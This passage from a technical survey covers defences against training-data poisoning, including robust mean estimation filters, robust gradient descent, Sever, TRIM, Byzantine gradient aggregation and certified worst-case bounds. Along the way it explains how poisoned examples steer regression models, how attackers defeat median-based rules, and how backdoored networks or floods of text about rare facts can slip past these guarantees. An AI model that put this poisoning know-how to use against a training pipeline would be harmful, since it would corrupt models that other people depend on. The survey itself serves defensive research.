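Here v·(x − μ) is how far the point x lies from the true mean in direction v. Under the conditions, deleting a fraction η of the clean sample cannot move its mean by more than δ, or its variance far from 1. They must hold for every possible deletion because the attacker chooses which clean points to replace. On a bell curve, cutting off one tail moves the mean the most. Deleting the highest 5% of points moves it by 0.11.

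Bell-curve data with variance 1 in every direction are very likely to be stable, with δ of order η√log(1/η), if the sample size is of order d/η². In the example, that is 4 million, ignoring constant factors. If the data are known only to have variance at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √η, and a sample size of order d/η is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The main lemma then says that if the largest variance of the corrupted sample in any direction is at most 1 + λ, its mean is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ηλ) of the true mean. To prove it, split the sample into its clean and bad points, and let g be the distance between the means of the two groups. The variance in the direction of this gap is at least

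(1 − η) × (variance of the clean points) + η(1 − η)g².

Stability keeps the variance of the clean points close to 1. If the total variance is at most 1 + λ, then g is at most of order √(λ/η) + δ/η. The bad points make up a fraction η of the sample, so they move its mean by ηg, which is at most of order √(ηλ) + δ. In the example, λ is 475 and √(ηλ) is 4.9, close to the true shift of 5. If the largest variance had been 1.2, √(ηλ) would have been 0.1.

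The learner can run this test on poisoned data without knowing which points are bad. It can't check stability this way, because stability is a property of the clean sample, which the learner never sees. The result is therefore an accuracy guarantee.

### The filter algorithm

If the test fails, the learner has to remove some points and try again. The version of the filter in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* works as follows.

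1. Compute the sample mean and find the direction v with the largest variance.
2. If this variance is at most 1 + λ, where λ is a suitable multiple of δ²/η, output the sample mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the sample mean along v. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring fraction η of the points and set all other scores to zero.
4. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then go back to step 1.

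In the example, the sample mean has moved 5 units towards the bad points, so they are 95 units from it and each has a score of 9,025. The clean points' scores average 26, which is their own variance of 1 plus 5², before step 3 sets most of them to zero. The 200,000 bad points have the top 5% of scores, and their scores are all equal, so step 4 removes them all at once. In the next round, no direction has a variance much above 1, so the algorithm stops.

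A more careful attacker would place the bad points closer in, among the more extreme clean ones. The filter then removes some clean points too, but on average at least as many bad ones, because a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score and the bad points have the larger total score. By stability, the clean points contribute a variance of about 1 in every direction, and the most extreme of them contribute little of it. If the measured variance is 1 + λ, with λ at least 8δ²/η, the bad points must cause most of the excess, and their scores add up to at least about two thirds of λn. The clean points that keep their scores contribute at most about a quarter of λn, plus smaller terms.

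This is enough over many rounds because the number of clean points missing from the sample plus the number of bad points still in it probably never triples. In the example this total starts at 400,000, because the attacker has deleted 200,000 clean points and added 200,000 bad ones. Its expected value never rises from one round to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so the chance that it ever triples is at most one third. As long as it doesn't triple, the lemma still applies with slightly worse constants, so the final error is of order δ with probability at least two thirds.

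If the learner removes points independently, a more careful analysis shows that the chance of failure is exponentially small. The learner can also reduce the weights of suspicious points instead of removing them at random, which eliminates this risk but may take as many as ηn rounds. In tests on real datasets with planted outliers, a version that drew one random cutoff per round and removed every point scoring above it usually finished in a few rounds.

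The original 2016 filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues depends on the type of data. For bell-curve data, it looks for a distance along v beyond which the sample has more points than a bell curve allows, and removes the points beyond it. A 2009 filter for learning linear classifiers also looked for directions of large variance, but it removed only points that had to be outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. The 2016 filter improved on this partly by accepting the loss of some clean points.

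Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another method in the same year. It first removes extreme points, which limits the total variance over all directions. At least half of the directions then have a variance close to 1, so the sample mean is reliable in those directions. The algorithm keeps that part of the mean, projects the data onto the remaining directions and repeats the process. Each round at least halves the number of dimensions, so going from 10,000 dimensions to one takes about 13 rounds. The method's error on bell-curve data has an extra factor of √log d, which is about 3 here.

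The filter also needs η as an input. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running it with a series of guesses and comparing the resulting estimates on held-out data. Blanc and colleagues showed that such comparisons can fail when an attacker has seen the test examples. To avoid this, the estimates have to come from a finite set fixed in advance. If the test sample is large enough, the comparisons between all pairs in the set are accurate before the attack, and the attacker can distort each one by only about the fraction of the test data that he controls.

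### Reweighting by descent

The learner can also treat the whole task as an optimisation problem, instead of removing points one round at a time. It gives each example a weight and looks for the weights that minimise the largest variance in any direction. No weight may exceed 1/(n − k), so the learner can discard at most k examples' worth of weight. The variance is measured around the weighted mean, which moves as the weights change. This makes the problem nonconvex, so an algorithm that improves the weights step by step could in principle get stuck at a bad solution.

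Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, prove that several simple descent methods nonetheless reach an accurate estimate if k/n is below one third. Earlier work showed that above this threshold a descent method can stop arbitrarily far from the best weights, and simulations in the 2026 paper show the same threshold. Each step needs only one top eigenvector, and the learner doesn't have to know how heavy the tails of the clean data are. For the standard versions, the part of the error due to stopping early shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving that error takes 16 times as many steps. A new version needs only four times as many, but each step takes more computation.

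Their bounds also replace d with the effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If 10 of the 10,000 measurements have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001, the effective rank is about 20. A learner then needs far fewer examples than a bound using d = 10,000 suggests.

### How small the error can be

Ignoring constant factors, at η = 5% the filter's error is about 0.09 for bell-curve data with known covariance (η√log(1/η)) and about 0.22 for data with bounded variance (√η). Neither figure depends on the dimension d. An attacker can cause an error close to the bell-curve figure by placing his points only 2 units from the true mean, which moves the mean by 0.1 and raises the variance in that direction to 1.14. Stability allows clean data to vary by about this much, so the filter can't treat the higher variance as evidence of an attack.

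No learner that assumes only bounded variance can guarantee an error of smaller order than √η. Suppose 95% of clean readings are 0 and 5% are 4.47, which gives a mean of 0.22 and a variance of 0.95. If the attacker replaces all the high readings with zeros, the sample looks the same as one from a source that always gives 0. As with the two spam filters, more data doesn't help, and the learner must be wrong by at least 0.11 for one of the two sources.

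For bell-curve data the unavoidable error is of order η, so the filter's error is worse than the best possible by a factor of √log(1/η), about 1.7 when η is 5%. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* describes an efficient algorithm that removes this factor if the attacker can only add points. If the attacker can also delete points, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove it. This evidence comes from the statistical query model, which covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as most known methods do. Any such algorithm that beats η√log(1/η) needs more than polynomial time. A slower method that examines higher moments of the data reaches order η, and its running time roughly matches this lower bound.

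The gap is wider when the data have light tails but an unknown covariance. With bounded fourth moments, for instance, a learner with unlimited computation can reach an error of order η^(3/4), about 0.11 at η = 5%, while general efficient methods reach only order √η. Oliveira and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence that efficient algorithms can't do better, though neither proves it. One is a lower bound for statistical query algorithms whose sample size grows more slowly than d², and the other comes from worst-case complexity theory.

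Learning the covariance first helps if the clean data follow a bell curve. The covariance depends on the averages of products of pairs of measurements, which a learner can estimate with a similar filter. The learner can start from a safe upper limit on the covariance, because corruption can greatly increase the apparent variance in a direction but can't reduce it much. However, there are about d² products, and the first analysis required a sample that grew with d³. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced this to about d²/η² and also tested the filters on synthetic and real data. For d = 10,000 and η = 5%, d²/η² is 40 billion examples, so the method is realistic only for much smaller d.

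### When only a few averages differ from zero

Far fewer examples can be enough if we know that at most k of the d averages are nonzero. The algorithm then only has to check for large variance in directions that involve a few measurements. With unlimited computing time, of order k log(d)/η² examples are enough. Finding such a direction is computationally hard, so efficient algorithms solve an easier version of the problem and need about k² log(d)/η² examples. Lower bounds in the statistical query model suggest that the extra factor of k is unavoidable for efficient algorithms. At k = 10 and d = 10,000, k² log d is about 920, so even the efficient method needs less than a tenth of the data the ordinary filter needs.

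Running time was the main obstacle, because for many kinds of data the only known approach took at least d⁴ steps. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) reduces this to about d² when k is small. In the example, that is a drop from 10¹⁶ steps to 10⁸, before factors that depend on k and η. The error is still close to order η for light-tailed data with known covariance. The paper also gives a correct proof of stability, after finding that earlier proofs were invalid because they applied a standard inequality to light-tailed distributions that it doesn't cover.

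For heavier tails, their method has an error of order √η and needs about k⁴ log(d)/η examples. At k = 10, this is more than the d/η that the ordinary filter needs, if the constants are similar, so sparsity saves data only when k is very small compared with d.

### How far an accurate estimate has to move

A bound on an estimate's distance from the true mean only loosely limits how much a small attack can change the estimate. Suppose an attacker replaces 400 of the 4 million examples, making η 0.01%. The estimate's error is about 0.05 with or without the attack, so the usual guarantee allows the attacker to move the estimate by about that much. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) study this movement directly in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. Designers of differentially private algorithms also care about it, because they add noise in proportion to how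 far changes in the data can move an output.

They prove that, for bell-curve data, hostile changes can move any estimator whose error on clean data is of the optimal order √(d/n) by at least the order of η + √(ηd/n). For the 400 examples this is about 0.0006, nearly all from the second term. That term would appear even without an attacker. An accurate estimate has to depend on its data, so replacing a random fraction η of the examples with fresh clean ones already moves it that much.

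A known estimator matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it isn't efficient to compute. In this example, it would let the attacker move the estimate at most roughly a hundredth as far as the usual guarantee allows.

### When most of the data are hostile

Everything so far assumes that most of the data are clean. Suppose only a fraction α = 10% is clean. The attacker can use the other 90% to build nine copies of the clean data, each with a different centre. The learner then sees ten equally plausible groups and can't tell which one is real.

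When only a small fraction α of the data is honest, an algorithm can still return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the true mean. This is called list-decodable learning. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant first studied it for estimating means in 2017, and gave an efficient algorithm for data with bounded variance. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error is of order 1/√α, which is nearly the best possible. At α = 10% this is about 3. For bell-curve data, the best possible error is of order √log(1/α), or about 1.5 at the same α. Both errors grow without limit as α approaches zero.

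A later algorithm, the multi-filter, adapts the filter to this setting, where the attacker's points may determine the centre and removing the points far from it, as the ordinary filter does, could discard clean data. If no direction has a large variance, the sample mean is a reasonable candidate. If some direction does, the multi-filter either removes points that are almost certainly bad or splits the sample into two overlapping sets, at least one of which keeps nearly all the clean points. It then repeats the process on each resulting set.

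When the algorithm splits a set in two, the squares of the two new sizes may not add up to more than the square of the original size. This stops the number of sets from growing too fast. For example, the algorithm may split 100 points into two overlapping sets of 70, but not into two sets of 80. At the end it needs to keep only the sets that hold at least a fraction α/2 of the original data. There are at most 4/α² of these, or 400 at α = 10%, and a final step merges their means into a list whose length is of order 1/α.

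Choosing from the list requires outside information, such as a few verified examples. Even in 10,000 dimensions, a handful can be enough to separate candidates several units apart. Each verified example is about 100 units from the true mean, but it typically deviates by only about 1 along the line between two candidates.

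## Robust gradients and trimmed losses in model training

Most training algorithms lower the average loss in small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on every example, averages these gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. An attacker who controls this average can determine the final parameters, so a robust estimate of the average should limit the damage.

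Suppose a model learns the slope θ of a line through the origin. If the loss on one example is ½(θx − y)², its gradient is (θx − y)x. Training starts at a slope of 0 with 99 clean examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2. Every clean gradient is −2, so the slope should rise. An attacker adds one example with x = 198 and y = −1. Its gradient at slope 0 is 198, which cancels the sum of the other 99, so training on the average gradient never leaves 0. The median of the 100 gradients is still −2, and an algorithm that follows the median reaches the correct slope of 2.

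Hoang (2024) proves in *The poison of dimensionality* that one poisoned example can make any linear or logistic regression trained with plain averaging end at whatever model the attacker chooses. The attack may need extreme inputs, so it can fail if, for instance, every pixel value must lie between 0 and 255.

### Robust gradient descent

A model with many parameters has high-dimensional gradients, so the learner needs one of the high-dimensional estimators from the previous section. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) uses the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala at every training step and proves guarantees under Huber contamination.

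No estimator recovers the gradient exactly, so they had to show that the errors don't build up over many steps. They assume that each estimate is off by at most

α‖θ − θ*‖ + β,

where θ* is now the model with the lowest average loss on clean data. The error can grow with the distance from θ* because clean gradients vary more when the model is far from it. In the slope example with varied inputs, a clean gradient is (θ − θ*)x². Doubling the distance doubles the spread of the clean gradients, which gives the attacker twice as much room to hide.

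The proof also assumes that the average loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Suppose a step along the exact gradient would halve the distance to θ*, and the gradient error can add back 0.2 times the distance plus 0.01. Each step then leaves at most 0.7 times the distance plus 0.01. Repeated steps bring the distance down to about 0.01/0.3 = 0.033. From a distance of 10, it takes about 16 steps for the starting point to matter less than the gradient errors. If α exceeds the minimum curvature, the error can cancel the progress and the proof fails.

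For linear regression with plenty of data, the final error is of order √(η log d) if extreme inputs and extreme noise are rare enough. The log d comes from the mean estimator, so a better estimator would improve the result. The method tolerates only a limited amount of contamination, and less if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. For linear regression, Prasad and colleagues show that the method fails with any gradient estimator once contamination exceeds a level that depends on the starting point.

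In their simulations with 10% contamination, their method's error stayed near 0.1 as the dimension grew, while the errors of least squares and four other methods increased. They also reconstructed photographs of faces after covering parts of them with blocks. Here its error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares, 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. These tests used randomly generated outliers, which are usually much weaker than an optimised attack.

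### Training first and filtering afterwards

Running a robust estimator at every step is slow. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) runs it only after ordinary training has finished, and works with any learner that approximately minimises an average loss.

1. Train a model on the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained model and subtract the average gradient.
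3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most, known as the top singular vector, and score each example by its squared component in that direction.
4. If the scores add up to less than a set threshold, output the model. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores above it, and go back to step 1.

In the slope example, ordinary training ends at a slope of 0, where each of the 99 clean examples has a gradient of −2 and the poisoned example has a gradient of 198. Their scores are 4 and 39,204, so the random cutoff almost certainly removes only the poisoned example. Retraining then gives a slope of 2, where all the gradients are zero, and the algorithm stops.

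The theorem allows strong contamination. It requires a set of good examples, making up at least a fraction 1 − η of the data, that meets two conditions at every model w under consideration:

variance of the good gradients in any direction ≤ σ²

distance from the average good gradient to the true average gradient ≤ σ√η

With probability at least 90%, Sever then outputs a model at which the true average loss can't fall faster than γ plus a constant times σ√η in any direction, where γ measures how precisely the ordinary learner minimises its loss. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, and quadrupling the corruption only doubles the second term.

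The proof reuses the argument for the filter algorithm, which shows that when the filter stops, the average gradient of the remaining examples is probably close to the true gradient. The learner has just trained on those examples, so their average gradient is nearly zero, and the true gradient must be small too.

A small gradient doesn't always mean a good model. If the loss is convex and the possible models lie within a distance r of some centre, the excess loss is of order rσ√η. If the loss is strongly convex with minimum curvature ξ, the excess is of order σ²η/ξ. Both estimates hold when γ is negligible. Without convexity, only a small gradient is guaranteed, and training may have stopped at a poor local minimum.

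### Sever's results on spam and drug data

The main experiments, published in 2018 and revised in 2019, used small models and a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. The attacker could add examples but not delete any.

For spam classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each, and tested it on 1,035 others. The error was 3% without poisoning. They tried 96 settings of a published poisoning attack. With 1% of emails poisoned, the worst error across these settings was 7.3% for Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% for the baselines, which included removing emails with a high loss, a large gradient or an unusual distance from the mean.

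With 3% poisoned emails, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. The classifier had labelled some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them. Once the first rounds had removed other poisoned emails, the classifier mislabelled these, and they got high scores. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused this problem.

The regression task was to predict the activity of drug compounds from 410 features, with 3,084 compounds for training and 1,000 for testing. The attack pushed the model towards predicting zero for every compound. With 10% poisoned data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 on clean data. When the attack was tuned against the baselines, most of them did worse than no defence because they removed mostly clean examples.

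These are good results, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The version for linear regression requires a sample of order d⁵/η², about 10¹⁵ examples for the drug data. The experimental setup also favoured the defender somewhat, since the number of removals depended on the true amount of poison and the regularisation strength came from clean data.

*Sever* lists as a weakness of its assumptions that real datasets often have a few directions with very large variance, which force the σ in its bound to be large. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) bounds the excess loss under the weaker condition that deleting a fraction η of the clean data can't move the average gradient far at any model. This is the first half of the stability condition from the previous section, applied to gradients.

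### Keeping the examples that fit

Another approach is to drop the examples with the highest loss. The learner chooses a model and a subset of a given size together to make the model's loss on that subset as low as possible. Suppose a training set has 100 clean examples and 20 poisoned ones, and the learner is given these numbers but not which examples are poisoned. There are more than 10²² ways to choose 100 examples out of 120, so the learner can't try them all.

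Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, use a method called TRIM for linear regression. It fits a model to a random subset of 100 examples, selects the 100 training examples with the smallest errors under that model, refits to those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Neither refitting nor reselecting can raise the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the process must end. In their tests, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

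They also prove a bound for the best subset and model. Let L be the mean squared error of ordinary least squares on the 100 clean examples. The clean examples are one of the available subsets, so the best subset has a total squared error of at most 100L. At least 80 of its examples are clean, and their mean squared error is therefore at most 100L/80 = 1.25L. The bound holds for any poisoned examples and any distribution of clean data.

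However, the bound doesn't cover the other 20 clean examples. Jagielski and colleagues assume that any large enough part of the clean data is representative, but the attacker can influence which examples the learner drops. If 20 clean records describe patients with a rare gene variant, the model could be badly wrong about all of them and still satisfy the bound.

TRIM may also never find the best subset. Suppose nine clean examples have x = 1 and y = 2, and one poisoned example has x = 10 and y = 0. TRIM keeps nine of the ten. Its random starting subset includes the poisoned example nine times out of ten, and least squares then gives a slope of 0.15. At this slope each clean example has an error of 1.85 and the poisoned one has an error of 1.48, so TRIM drops a clean example, gets the same slope again and stops.

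A poisoned example with a large input can pull the fitted line towards itself until its error is small. Sever would still catch the poisoned example here, because the gradient multiplies the error by the input. After training on all ten examples, the gradient is −1.8 for each clean example and 16.5 for the poisoned one.

Alternating methods are more reliable if the attacker can't change the inputs. Prasad and colleagues point out that TORRENT, an earlier algorithm of this kind, has strong guarantees when only the responses y are corrupted, but did poorly in their tests when the inputs were corrupted too.

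Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on datasets of Warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with up to 20% poisoned data. Without a defence, their attacks raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. For one model, they changed the predicted Warfarin dose by a median of 139%. For the two main types of regression, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's and took about 0.02 seconds. But the attacks targeted ordinary regression rather than TRIM, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who knows the defence and looks for starting points from which it fails.

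TRIM also requires an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimates from 0% to 10%. If the estimate was too low, some poison remained, and if it was too high, TRIM discarded useful data. Both mistakes increased the test error.

### Efficient learning of linear classifiers

A bound on the loss bounds the number of mistakes only indirectly. For the losses used by support vector machines and logistic regression, the theorem in *Sever* allows an excess loss of order η^(1/4), which is about 0.32 at η = 1%. Stronger assumptions about the inputs give much better guarantees for linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by checking whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold.

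*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives an efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Under malicious noise at rate η, its error is of order η regardless of the dimension, which is within a constant factor of the unavoidable error, η/(1 − η). The guarantee requires that some such classifier label all the clean data correctly, and that the clean inputs have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a log-concave distribution. Log-concave distributions include bell curves and uniform distributions over a ball.

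The algorithm starts with a rough classifier and concentrates on a band of examples near its boundary, where the remaining mistakes are. It reduces the weight of examples that create too much variance in this band, refits the classifier and repeats this in a narrower band.

A guarantee against malicious noise doesn't automatically extend to nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues can convert a learner that tolerates malicious noise into one that tolerates nasty noise if it works for every distribution of inputs or ignores contradictory examples, though in the second case the converted learner tolerates only about half the noise rate. The guarantee of Awasthi, Balcan and Long covers only inputs drawn from a log-concave distribution. If an attacker deletes clean examples of his choice, the rest may no longer follow such a distribution, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

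Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart handle this case in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017). When inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction, their efficient algorithm learns linear classifiers with error of order η, again the best possible up to a constant. Under this distribution, the averages of the label and of the label times each feature determine the classifier, so the learner can estimate these averages robustly by filtering outliers and build the classifier from them. Word counts in emails are far from bell curves, so neither result gives a guarantee for a real spam filter.

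### False gradients from hostile machines

When many machines train a model together, each computes gradients on its own data and sends them to a server. A faulty or hostile machine can send any numbers in their place. Researchers call this a Byzantine failure, and it was to handle such failures that they developed many of the robust rules for combining gradients.

The hostile machine is at least as powerful as someone who poisons data, because it can send a new false gradient at every step, while the gradients of a poisoned example are determined by the example and the current model. Robust rules designed for distributed training therefore also defend against poisoning. Hoang shows that the hostile machine and the data poisoner are equally powerful for a single step of linear or logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, because every possible gradient is the gradient of some example.

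Limiting the damage at each step may not protect the final model. Hoang studied two popular rules, the geometric median and the clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them. As long as most examples are honest, an attacker can shift the result of either rule only a limited distance at each step. Yet with H honest examples, P poisoned ones and at least 169H²/P² parameters, the attacker can almost certainly make training stop at any linear or logistic regression model he chooses. The theorem assumes that the honest inputs have no preferred direction.

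An attacker can attack linear regression trained with the geometric median of the gradients by drawing ordinary-looking inputs and labelling them with the model he wants the learner to end up with. At that model, the poisoned examples have a gradient of exactly zero. The H honest examples have gradients that pull the geometric median away from zero, but in high dimensions these pulls mostly cancel, and with D parameters their total is at most about 13H/√D. If the number of poisoned examples, P, is at least this large, the median stays at zero and training stops at the attacker's model.

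With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, this happens at about 1.7 million parameters. At that size the main theorem also requires about 150 billion honest examples, although a variant needs fewer. In experiments on synthetic data and on images of digits and clothing, discarding some of the model's features reduced the attacker's influence but also made the model less expressive.

The theorem covers only these two rules, though Hoang suggests that defence in high dimensions might be hopeless with any reasonable rule. The plain average would resist this attack, since 1% of zeros would shrink the honest gradient by only 1%. Estimators that check the variance in every direction also resist the attacks that defeat the plain average. *Sever* proves an error bound for linear regression that doesn't grow with the dimension, if the inputs are well behaved and there are enough of them.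 The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the choice of rule.

### High dimension and varied data

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure (*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, 2022). Such models learn from unverified text by millions of users, memorise a lot of it, and have an enormous number of parameters. Honest users also differ widely. Training depends on estimating average gradients, and known limits on robust averaging get worse as the number of parameters and the differences between users grow. They conclude that making these models secure must greatly reduce their accuracy.

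If a user contributes m examples, their average gradient typically lies about σ√(d/m) from the true gradient. With d = 1 billion parameters, m = 1,000 examples and σ = 1, that distance is 1,000. But the variance in any single direction is only 1/1,000, so the filter algorithm can still have a small error.

The filter needs a sample of order d/η. With d = 1 billion parameters and η = 1%, that is about 100 billion users, more than there are people. High dimension is thus an obstacle to the known proofs, but it doesn't imply a minimum error for training, because ordinary training also succeeds without accurately estimating every coordinate of the gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that secure training is unlikely to be easier than secure averaging.

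Their point about varied users is stronger, because it holds in any dimension. Suppose 30% of honest users would complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player with "Roger Federer". If an attacker controls 5% of all users and has them all give the same answer, the share rises to 33.5%. No algorithm can tell the attacker's users from the honest users who chose Federer by their answers alone.

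The effect is far greater on rare topics. If one honest text in 100,000 mentions a certain medicine, an attacker who controls one text in 10,000 can write ten times as many texts about it as everyone else combined. These texts hardly change the model's average error. The argument therefore applies best to facts that a model must memorise from a few sources, and less well to patterns that most honest users share.

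### Why the assumptions are hard to check in deep networks

A robust gradient method works only as well as its assumption about clean gradients holds. For linear regression, conditions on the inputs and the noise are enough to limit the gradients over a bounded set of models. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights of the others. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes abx. Under the loss used earlier, with x = 1, y = 0 and a = b = 1, the gradient for a is (abx − y)bx = 1. If b rises to 10, the gradient for a rises to 100 on the same data.

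The theorem in *Sever* requires the variance bound to hold at every model under consideration, because the attacker influences which models training visits. A defender can measure gradients at the models that training visits, but can't test all the others, and doesn't know which of the measured gradients are clean. Language data make this harder. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that gradient sizes for such data follow a power law, so a few examples have gradients much larger than the rest and σ may be very large.

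Even if the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a small gradient on clean data. A network with a backdoor can fit the clean data almost perfectly, so its gradient there is close to zero and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Recent work on mean estimation has relaxed some of these requirements. The 2026 descent methods of Oliveira and colleagues can be run without knowing how heavy the tails of the clean data are, and their bounds depend on the effective rank instead of the full dimension. Using the effective rank would help if a network's gradients varied mostly in a few directions. But their result covers estimating one mean from a fixed set of points, while a guarantee for training has to cover every model that the attacker could make the algorithm visit.

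## Removing outliers before training and bounding the worst attack

The general theorems for *Sever* and similar methods rely on assumptions about clean gradients that are hard to check on real data. In 2017 Steinhardt and colleagues took a narrower approach, computing an approximate limit on the loss that any attacker could cause for a given dataset and a simple defence.

The defender chooses a feasible set of examples that look plausible, discards every training example outside it, and trains on the rest by empirical risk minimisation. The attacker knows the defence and has seen the clean data. The attacker can add examples but can't change or delete existing ones. This can happen when a company collects reviews from anyone with an account. In this section, η is the number of added examples divided by the number of clean ones, so η = 30% means 30 added for every 100 clean examples, or 23%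 of the enlarged training set.

The experiments used two filters together. The sphere filter discards examples that are too far from the centre of their own class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres, so it catches an example labelled "1" that lies among the 7s even if its total distance from the centre of the 1s is normal.

### Deriving the bound

The defender cares about the loss on new data. If the dataset is large enough, this is close to the average loss on the n clean training examples. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the poisoned examples can only increase the total:

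test loss ≈ (1/n) × (loss on clean data) ≤ (1/n) × (loss on clean and poisoned data)

Now suppose that the defender trains on all of the clean data, including the clean outliers that the filter would have removed. Training then minimises exactly the quantity on the right. The worst case is therefore

M = max over feasible poison, min over θ, of (1/n) × (loss on clean and poisoned data).

M is hard to compute directly, because the attacker has to anticipate how the learner will respond to a whole set of poisoned examples. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order, so that the learner commits to a model first and the attacker responds to it. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound. It is also much easier to compute, because the best attack on a fixed model puts every poisoned example at the feasible point with the highest loss. Hence M is at most the minimum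 over θ of

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + η × (highest loss of any feasible example).

Every model gives a valid upper bound, and searching for a better model only tightens it.

Suppose half of the clean examples are at x = 2 with label +1 and half at x = −2 with label −1. The model predicts the sign of wx, and its loss is the hinge loss that support vector machines use, max(0, 1 − ywx). If the feasible set runs from −4 to 4 and η = 3%, the model w = ½ has no loss on the clean data and a loss of 3 on the worst feasible example, x = 4 with label −1. The bound is 0.03 × 3 = 0.09. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error can't exceed 9%. If the feasible set ran from −100 to 100, the lowest value of U would be 1.03, which is too high to limit the error.

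The true damage in the first case is zero, because under this attack the learner also ends up with w = ½, which classifies all the clean data correctly. The entire 0.09 is loss on the poisoned examples, which doesn't matter to users, so the bound is tight only when the model fits the poison well.

### Finding the bound and an attack together

An online learning algorithm minimises U, and it produces an attack along the way. Each round has three steps.

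1. Find the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute U for the current model and keep the lowest value so far.
3. Move the model a small step in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus η times the loss on the new example.

After ηn rounds, the algorithm has a full set of poisoned examples and an upper bound on M. Training on the clean data plus these examples gives a lower bound. The gap between the bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its sequence of models performed per round than the best single model in hindsight. For convex losses, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so on large datasets the attack is nearly the best possible by this measure.

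The derivation made two approximations. The first was to use training loss in place of test loss. This is reasonable for linear models with bounded weights and inputs, where the gap between the two losses is of order 1/√n by standard theory, which rules out attacks that work by overfitting. The second was to ignore the clean outliers that the filter removes. This could distort the bound if the filter is strict and those outliers include the only examples of some rare but important kind.

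Computing the bound also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to test a defence on known datasets before deployment.

The method doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is nonconvex and the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. It also assumes the attacker poisons the data once, before training. Later work has partly relaxed both restrictions. *Abstract Gradient Training* certifies training by gradient descent, and Sosnin and colleagues compute the worst case exactly for small models.

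Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, handle an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned example in response. Poisoned examples arrive with a fixed probability and must come from a feasible set. To bound the attacker's long-run average gain, they choose a function λ of the model and find the largest value, over all models θ and feasible examples, of

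gain(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ),

where θ′ is the model after the next update. In the long run λ(θ′) and λ(θ) have the same average, so they cancel, and the average gain can't exceed this maximum. Any λ gives a valid bound, just as any model gives a valid U. So far they have computed such bounds for estimating means and for linear classifiers.

### When the filter knows the true class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an "oracle" defence whose filters use the true class centres. Nobody could deploy it, but if it fails on a dataset, a realistic filter of the same kind is unlikely to do better.

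The oracle defence worked well on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST-1-7) and dogs from fish (Dogfish). With η = 30%, no attack tested pushed the error of a support vector machine above 4%, and the certified upper limits on error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Except at small η, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so their loss added little to the bound. Two older attacks did less damage than the one the algorithm produced. Label flipping was too weak, and gradient methods seemed to get stuck.

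The result was much worse for IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the learner sorts into positive and negative. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the poison had to pass the oracle's filters and consist of whole-number word counts. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Each irrelevant word adds a dimension the attacker can use but doesn't move the two classes further apart.

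On text, the upper bound was also well above the damage from the best attack found, partly because the bound allows fractional word counts, which a real attack can't use.

### When the attacker can move the centres

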